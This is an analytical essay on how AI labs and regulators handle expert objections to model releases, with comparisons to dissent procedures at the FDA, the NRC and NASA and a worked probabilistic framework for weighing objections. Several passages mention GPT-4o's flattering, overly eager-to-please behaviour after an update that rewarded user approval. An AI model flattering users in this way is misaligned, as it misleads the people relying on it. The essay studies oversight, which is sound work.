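Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Like OpenAI's framework, it addresses catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a complaint that a model flatters people. Its main instrument is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers all its public models.

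Internal experts draft the report, and the company then asks other staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence. It usually also consults trusted outsiders. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The procedure has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

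They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Unlike an OpenAI tester, an internal critic at Anthropic can therefore count on the directors seeing the criticism. But the directors see it after the decision, and nobody has to reply to it. The requirement mentions only internal comments, so an outside evaluator's objection could reach the chief executive without reaching the board or the Trust.

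The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, lists this requirement among the additional oversight commitments for special cases. It gives two bodies outside management a veto when the company would have the most obvious reason to convince itself that a release is justified.

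An outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of changes.

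Anthropic would ask these reviewers to publish their disagreements within 30 days. Apart from confidential information, they could publish anything they liked, including criticism of how the company had treated them. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. But the reviewers' objections may appear more than a month after the chief executive has decided, because Anthropic can wait up to a week after informing the board before it sends them the report. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

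Anthropic also doesn't have to publish a risk analysis with every release. It must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the analysis of a smaller update can wait for the next risk report. Someone who objects to such an update may therefore have no document in which to record the objection before it is released.

Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and more than one person can receive these reports. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect employees who report from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter. This channel works well for someone who has seen a colleague skip a required test, but it is of little use to someone who thinks a release is unwise even though everyone followed the rules. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit,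 because it covers whether procedure was followed and not whether the decisions were right.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite made this limit more important. The company had committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now says it can't promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if a careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. A critic could previously point to a required safeguard that was missing, but may now have to persuade the chief executive that a release does more harm than good, which is much harder to show. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

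### Google's capability levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack. It also sets an alert threshold below each of the most serious levels, to give warning before a model reaches that level. This is where an evaluator's judgement has a defined role, because expert assessments can count towards an alert alongside test scores.

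After an alert, Google studies how close the model is to the dangerous level, consulting inside and outside experts "as needed", and plans a response. If the model has reached that level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may consider what other companies' models can already do. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

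Under the framework, a model that has reached none of the levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk. An objector who agrees that the model has reached none of them, but thinks it is dangerous in another way, has to rely on Google's other safety rules.

Google can give a model to a few trusted testers before doing the full assessment if the "appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named several internal councils that could approve a response plan, including one on the safety of highly capable AI. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section added in April 2026 thin, and concludes that Google still relies on its own judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

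### What European and Californian law add

A company that wants to sell a large general-purpose model in the European Union can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code normally requires outside evaluation of the most capable models. A signatory can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

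OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets European and Californian law, is looser on this point, saying that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts. OpenAI does commit to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what changes could invalidate that reasoning. An objector could use such a list, because showing that one of those changes has happened is easier than reopening the whole decision.

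Under the code, a company's report to the European Commission should include any available reports by its outside evaluators. An objection could therefore reach a regulator in writing, but the evaluator couldn't block the release. The Commission, by contrast, has been able since August 2026 to enforce its right to test a model and, if it finds a serious risk, to make the company restrict or withdraw the model. A government tester's objection has legal force in Europe if the Commission acts on it, but under the labs' own policies it is only advice. OpenAI, for example, draws on feedback from the US government "where appropriate".

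California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

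Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. This comes closer to a duty to answer an objection than anything in the labs' release procedures, but the company only has to report progress, not explain why it disagrees. An outside evaluator isn't an employee, and a tester who only finds that a chatbot is too eager to please would struggle to show a catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't require the state to approve a model before release.

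European law and OpenAI's own rules could both, in theory, cover a chatbot that manipulates people. European law treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference, which looked quite different from GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often the best remedy.

### How the FDA, the nuclear regulator and NASA handle dissent

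Three US agencies have formal channels for experts who think a decision is wrong even though nobody has broken a rule. Each channel takes the objection to someone more senior, who has to decide, but none lets the objector veto the decision.

| Agency | How a formal dissent starts | Who considers it | Highest appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | A scientist puts the dispute in writing | Managers in the scientist's part of the agency, then a review board | The commissioner |
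| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | An employee submits a "differing professional opinion" in writing | A panel of three, one of them from a list the employee proposes, advises a senior manager | For most staff, the agency's most senior career official |
| NASA | A team member disagrees and asks for a higher-level decision | The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their positions, and the next level of management decides | The administrator |

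The FDA introduced its procedure in 2009 and updated it in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists notes that each of the agency's centres can choose whether to follow the recommended practices, such as holding a special briefing or consulting an advisory committee. It wants the FDA to require these practices and to bring in impartial outsiders.

In 2016, Ellis Unger, a senior FDA reviewer, used the procedure to challenge Janet Woodcock's decision to approve the drug eteplirsen. The acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, led the review of his appeal and also doubted the evidence. Robert Califf, then in his first term as commissioner, deferred to Woodcock. The appeal didn't change the outcome, but the commissioner had to take responsibility for it, and the agency published both sides' arguments.

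Members of FDA advisory committees have no such channel. About a third of the committee that had opposed aducanumab resigned after the drug was approved, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation also cites a 3D Communications survey of more than 400 committee members, in which 94% said the FDA should develop a way to tell them why it went against their advice. Members of OpenAI's well-being council, who also advise from outside, could reasonably ask for the same.

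At the NRC, an employee who won't endorse a draft document can file a written "non-concurrence", which stays with the document. Employees can use a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. Michael Peck, who had been an NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until the owner showed otherwise. A panel disagreed, and in 2014 the agency rejected his appeal. We can't judge who was right from the years without a large earthquake nearby, because both sides expected one to be rare.

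The most useful part of the NRC's method for a lab to copy is letting the objector propose a panel member. A manager who picks every reviewer can choose people who already support the release. OpenAI's leadership appoints its whole Safety Advisory Group, so the same problem could arise there.

NASA strengthened its process for handling dissent after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Engineers had worried that foam had damaged the wing during launch, and managers had not pursued their requests for images of the wing. Team members can now agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a higher-level ruling. The middle option would help an AI lab distinguish mild misgivings from a wish to stop a release.

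In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials didn't take the dispute further, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. The objection could still have been right, because even if the chance of disaster had been one in 50, far too high for many people, the shuttle would have come back 98% of the time.

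The objectors lost in all three cases, but these are well-known disputes, so they don't show how often dissenters succeed. The number of formal dissents would also be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that an agency makes good decisions or that its staff fear for their careers despite rules against retaliation.

These channels could be too slow for AI releases, since Peck waited more than a year for a final answer and a lab may plan to launch within days. But when a decision is urgent, NASA lets the two sides present their arguments to the next manager in person and complete the paperwork afterwards.

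## How much should an objection count against good metrics?

Whoever hears an appeal, at NASA or at an AI lab, still has to decide how much an expert's objection should count against favourable results. One method is Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory. It starts with the share of updates that have serious faults, then adjusts that figure for each piece of evidence, based on how much more or less often the evidence appears with faulty updates than with sound ones.

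### A worked example

Suppose a lab makes 20,000 updates and 5% of them have a serious fault. The metrics pass 80% of the faulty updates and 95% of the sound ones. The expert testers, as a group, object to 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, and the number of updates is unrealistically large to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers.

| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
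| All updates | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Pass the metrics | 800 | 18,050 |
| Pass the metrics, but testers object | 480 | 1,805 |

Of the 2,285 updates in the last row, which passed but drew an objection, 480 (21%) are faulty. Such an objection is therefore probably a false alarm, but it raises the chance of a serious fault about fivefold, from the 4% for all updates that pass. The good metrics lower the chance after an objection only slightly, from the 24% it would be if the lab had no metrics.

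Now suppose the metrics include a good test for this kind of fault and pass only 10% of the faulty updates. Then 100 faulty updates pass, and the testers object to 60 of them. The chance of a fault after an objection is 60 in 1,865, or 3%.

The same sum is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that an update is faulty with the chance that it is sound:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (0.60 / 0.10) × (0.80 / 0.95).

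Before either piece of evidence, the odds of a fault are 1 to 19. The objection multiplies them by 6 and the passing metrics multiply them by 0.84, which gives odds of 0.27, or a probability of 21%. With the better test, the metrics' factor falls to 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11. A manager therefore needs to ask whether the metrics would have caught the fault the testers suspect, which matters much more than how high the scores are. A mathematics benchmark passes flattering and candid models equally often, so its factor for flattery is 1 and a pass is no evidence against flattery. GPT-4o's metrics had a gap of this kind.

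The testers' false alarm rate matters just as much. If they objected to 40% of sound updates instead of 10%, an objection in the first case would mean only a 6% chance of a fault.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the metrics and the testers err independently. Among faulty updates, those that pass the metrics must be just as likely to draw an objection as those that fail, and the same must hold among sound updates. Real errors may not be independent. A fault that appears only after weeks of conversation could escape both checks, while testers who deliberately probe what the metrics leave out would be best at catching the faults that the metrics miss. If the overall rates stay the same, the chance of a fault can range from 17% to 39% in the first case and from zero to just under 10% in the second, depending on how much the errors overlap, so the first case is always more worrying.

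### When to hold the release

A 21% chance of a fault isn't a decision. Let *D* be the cost of holding a sound update and *L* the cost of releasing a faulty one, and let *p* be the chance that the update is faulty. Releasing it has an expected cost of *pL*, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Holding is cheaper when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If *L* is ten times *D*, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. The lab should hold the update in the first case and release it in the second.

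Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which compares the expected results of treating and not treating. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *D* gives the lab's rule.

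A lab doesn't need precise estimates of *L* and *D* to use it. In the first case, holding the release is right whenever a faulty release would do at least four times as much harm as a needless delay. In the second, holding is right only if a faulty release would do more than 30 times as much harm. Many disagreements about *L* and *D* won't change the answer.

The decision depends heavily on whose losses the lab counts. Much of the harm from a delay falls on the lab, through lost sales or a lost lead over a rival, while much of the harm from a fault falls on users. If the true ratio is ten but the lab bears only a fifth of the harm from a fault, it will act as if the ratio were two. Its threshold then rises from 9% to 33%, and it releases the update in the first case.

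People also depart from the formula when they know it. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, six short cases about blood clots in the lung and a form of leukaemia. The cases included the benefits and harms of treatment, and the instructions included the threshold. Fewer participants chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the rule predicts. But a model that combined the calculation with intuition and anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the calculation alone. The day before a launch, a manager may imagine regretting a cancelled announcement much more vividly than regretting a harm that might never happen, so a lab would do well to agree on *L* and *D* before anyone objects.

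### The case for trusting the numbers

The best argument against deferring to testers comes from a long line of research in which simple formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as experts. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces this research to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. Burgess scored each prisoner on 21 yes-or-no facts, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added up the favourable answers. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable answers offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

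Burgess also compared his sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of success on parole were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the sum had to classify everyone.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in a book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and concluded that the formulas were almost never worse. Recht summarises two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions, mostly in medicine and psychology. Formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in 46% of them, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in under 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 48 predictions. Formulas were more accurate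 in 52% of them, there was no real difference in 38%, and experts were more accurate in 10%.

Formulas can predict outcomes much better than experts do. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The correlation with later job performance was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information about the applicants. For university grades, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.48. In the strictest version of the analysis, which estimates how a formula would do on new applicants, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but never reversed.

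A more recent paper, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgements about whether people would offend, and likewise found that scores from standard risk tools predicted better than unaided opinion. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) looked at formulas that imitate a person's way of weighing the evidence but apply it consistently. These formulas were usually more accurate than the person they imitated, with no clear difference between experts and novices.

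The closest parallel to a manager who holds back an update with good scores is a judge who overrides an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in one US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends release or detention, but the judges can override it. They overrode it for 12% of the defendants it would have released and 54% of those it would have detained, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases at random.

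A sceptic about testers could reasonably conclude that a lab should set its pass marks, release whatever meets them, and give vibe checks no weight. Listening only to testers who sound confident wouldn't help. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* covers 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians who judged mental health or psychological questions. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was only 0.15.

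### Why the research doesn't settle the matter

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition under the rules of these studies. Suppose that 30% of a group of prisoners with the same recorded facts later reoffend. Anyone who has only those facts must make the same prediction for each man, and the prediction with the best average score depends only on that 30%. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The forecast with the best average Brier score is 30% for every man in the group. A formula fitted to good past records will come close to that forecast, and an expert can beat it only by knowing something the records leave out.

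Predicting by formula works when there are only a few possible outcomes, a computer can read the data, and the future resembles the past. A lab's launch metrics usually aren't even formulas for predicting harm. Burgess built his score from facts that had separated men who reoffended from men who didn't, but a benchmark average or user preference score wasn't built by comparing past updates that later caused serious harm with those that didn't. The research therefore gives a manager no reason to trust a metric just because it is numerical.

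Meehl's work does give managers reason to distrust their own sense of how the evidence adds up. Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at gathering information and much worse at combining it. For a lab, that suggests asking the testers, then combining any objection with the metrics by a fixed rule, such as the odds formula above, instead of letting an executive decide by instinct how much the objection counts.

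The rule would need to be updated because, as Recht points out, statistical rules lose accuracy as the world changes. Testers' error rates measured on last year's models may not hold for this year's.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself described an exception. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should drop the table's prediction, because the injury is decisive and the table doesn't include it.

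Experts tend to see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Kuncel and colleagues report that what experts know beyond a simple formula usually adds little or nothing to its accuracy. When an expert said that a case was different, Meehl's approach was to count how often that expert had been right when saying so before. The bail study suggests that this is worth doing, since about 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it.

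These judges were more likely to use relevant facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave weight to drug use and to whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts, including race, and reacted to vivid but unrelated events. After they heard that one defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. A tester who has just lived through a scandal about flattery may likewise be too quick to see flattery in a model's answers for a while.

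A tester's unease is seldom enough by itself to override good metrics, but it is a good reason to investigate. The objection becomes much stronger if it concerns behaviour that none of the metrics measure, and if the tester can produce conversations in which other people see the same problem. A known cause also strengthens it. For example, OpenAI's new reward for user approval made a complaint about flattery more plausible than it would have been if the update had changed only the model's arithmetic.

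When a tester can't say what is wrong, the lab can still check whether other people notice a problem. It could give six of them the old and new versions without labels and ask each one separately which version seems off. If they were only guessing, the chance that all six would pick the new version is 1 in 64. That result would suggest that the new version feels different in a way people dislike, though not that the difference is dangerous.

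### How models differ from drugs

Drug regulators' experience with objections needs some adjustment before it applies to AI, because models differ from drugs in ways that change *D*, *L* and the testers' error rates.

**Rollback.** OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within a week of releasing a flattering one, while the FDA took more than seven years after approving lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug with a possible cancer risk, to request its withdrawal. A quick reversal lowers *L*, but only if somebody notices the fault, and it can't undo a death. Suppose a fault does harm equal to half of *D* every day. If the lab finds and reverses it in four days, *L* is twice *D* and the threshold is 33%, so the update with a 21% chance of a fault should go out. If the fault is subtle and takes 90 days to find, *L* is 45 times *D* and the threshold is 2%, so even the update in the second case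 should wait.

When updates are frequent, holding one back deprives users of only a few weeks of modest improvement. *D* is therefore small compared with its value for a drug such as selinexor, whose first patients mostly had less than a year to live. But a small update is also less likely to have a serious fault. If only 1% of updates had one, the chance of a serious fault after an objection in the first case would be 5%, below the threshold.

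Frequent updates also let a lab learn its testers' error rates faster than the FDA can learn from about one override a year. Suppose five of 100 updates were faulty, and the testers objected to three of those and to nine of the 95 sound ones. The lab could estimate fairly well how often they raise false alarms (between about 4% and 17% of the time), but the rate at which they catch real faults could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

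Testers who work for the developer may hesitate to object to a launch their managers want. If that holds back weak complaints more than strong ones, testers might object to 30% of faulty updates and 3% of sound ones. An objection in the first case would then indicate a 31% chance of a fault instead of 21%. Silence would be less reassuring, because the chance of a fault in an update that drew no objection would rise from 1.9% to 3.1%.

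**Having more users does not by itself lower the threshold.** The threshold depends only on the ratio between *D* and *L*, and both grow with the number of users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2025. A fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 would harm 50,000 of them, but the benefits of a good update would reach the same 500 million people. Testing is better value for a widely used model, because paying staff to run a test costs about the same however many people use the model.

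**Open weights.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. They can't recall the copies, whereas a drug regulator can at least take a medicine off the shelves. Other people can also strip out the model's safeguards. Publishing the weights raises *L* more than any other difference on this list. If it makes *L* 100 times *D*, the threshold falls to 1%, and the lab should hold even the update with a 3% chance of a fault.

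### Choosing a response

Besides releasing an update or holding it until the developers change it, a lab can test it further. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gave doctors two thresholds. They would do nothing when a disease was very unlikely, treat at once when it was very likely, and order a test only in between.

For the lab, suppose a test for the fault costs a fifth of *D*, mostly in delay. It catches 80% of faulty updates and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and its errors are independent of the earlier ones. With *L* at ten times *D*, the expected costs, in units of *D*, are:

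- release now: 10*p*
- hold: 1 − *p*
- test first, then hold only if the update fails: 0.2 + 2*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

Testing has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a fault is between about 4% and 24%, so it isn't worth the delay at 3%, but at 21% it is slightly better than an outright hold. If the update fails the test, the chance of a fault rises to 68% and the lab should stop. If it passes, the chance falls to 6% and the lab can release it.

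| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The metrics would very probably have caught the fault, and the lab can reverse the release quickly | Release, with a written answer to the objector |
| The lab can check the fault in days | Named test before release |
| The fault would appear only in long or ordinary use, and the harm would be mild and reversible | Limited rollout, with someone looking for that fault |
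| A fault is likely, or the harm would be grave and permanent and no good test exists | Full stop until the developers change the model |

A limited rollout is a test on real people, so any harm to them counts against it. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a lab would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including someone it affects, and on average three of them would be harmed. That may be acceptable if the fault is bad advice about a recipe. If the fear is that the model will encourage someone to kill themselves, the lab should first try simulated conversations or have clinicians play distressed users.

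Some objections need a decision about values rather than more evidence. The dispute among Google's staff over Bard was in effect about *L*. A written answer would have forced whoever approved the launch to say how much harm they thought acceptable, and others could then have challenged that judgment.

A written answer is also useful when the objector is probably wrong. The lab can use it to record what it would expect to see if the objection were right, such as more complaints about a particular kind of model response, so that someone knows to watch for it after launch.

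### What a veto would cost

The simplest way to protect objectors would be to let any one of them stop a release. To see the effect, suppose the lab has three testers who judge separately, and each objects to 60% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones. For an update that has passed the metrics in the first case, the chance of a fault depends heavily on how many testers object.

| Testers who object | Chance of a serious fault |
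|---|---|
| None of 3 | 0.4% |
| 1 of 3 | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 41% |
| All 3 | 91% |

The chance stays below the 9% threshold if only one of the three testers objects and that tester is no more expert than the other two, but it rises far above the threshold if a majority objects. These figures are more extreme than real ones would be, because real testers share blind spots and, unless the lab collects their verdicts independently, influence each other.

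Of the 18,850 updates that pass the metrics, 800 are faulty and 18,050 are sound. If any tester could veto a release, the lab would stop 749 of the faulty updates but also 4,892 of the sound ones. Under majority rule, it would stop only 518 faulty updates and 505 sound ones. If *L* is ten times *D*, the total harm from mistakes would be 8,000 times *D* if the lab ignored its testers, about 5,400 under the veto and about 3,300 under majority rule. The veto is the best of the three only when a faulty release does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless delay, which is plausible for open weights or for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

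False alarms become more common as the lab adds testers. If each tester had a veto, ten testers would block 65% of sound updates. Managers would then have a strong incentive to recruit fewer testers, choose agreeable ones or stop asking, much as the FDA can avoid disagreeing with its panels by not convening them.

A veto also gives testers leverage. Someone who wants more staff, a different product plan or a delay that helps a rival team could threaten to object, and the lab couldn't easily tell this from honest concern, because testers can say a model "feels off" without proof. It is at least as likely that testers will stay quiet when they should speak up. A tester who knows that one objection will cancel a launch may not mention a mild doubt, and the lab would lose an early hint that is quick to check. If an objection triggers two days of testing instead, testers gain little by objecting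 strategically and have less to fear from raising a mild doubt.

Labs could also ask testers for the probability of a serious fault and score it later with the Brier score. Suppose a tester thinks the probability is 20%. Reporting 20% gives an expected penalty of 0.16, and exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.65, so a tester who cares about their record does best by being honest. Labs can't score forecasts this way for updates they hold back, because nobody learns whether those updates would have done harm. A lab could partly fix this by continuing to test some of the versions it didn't release.
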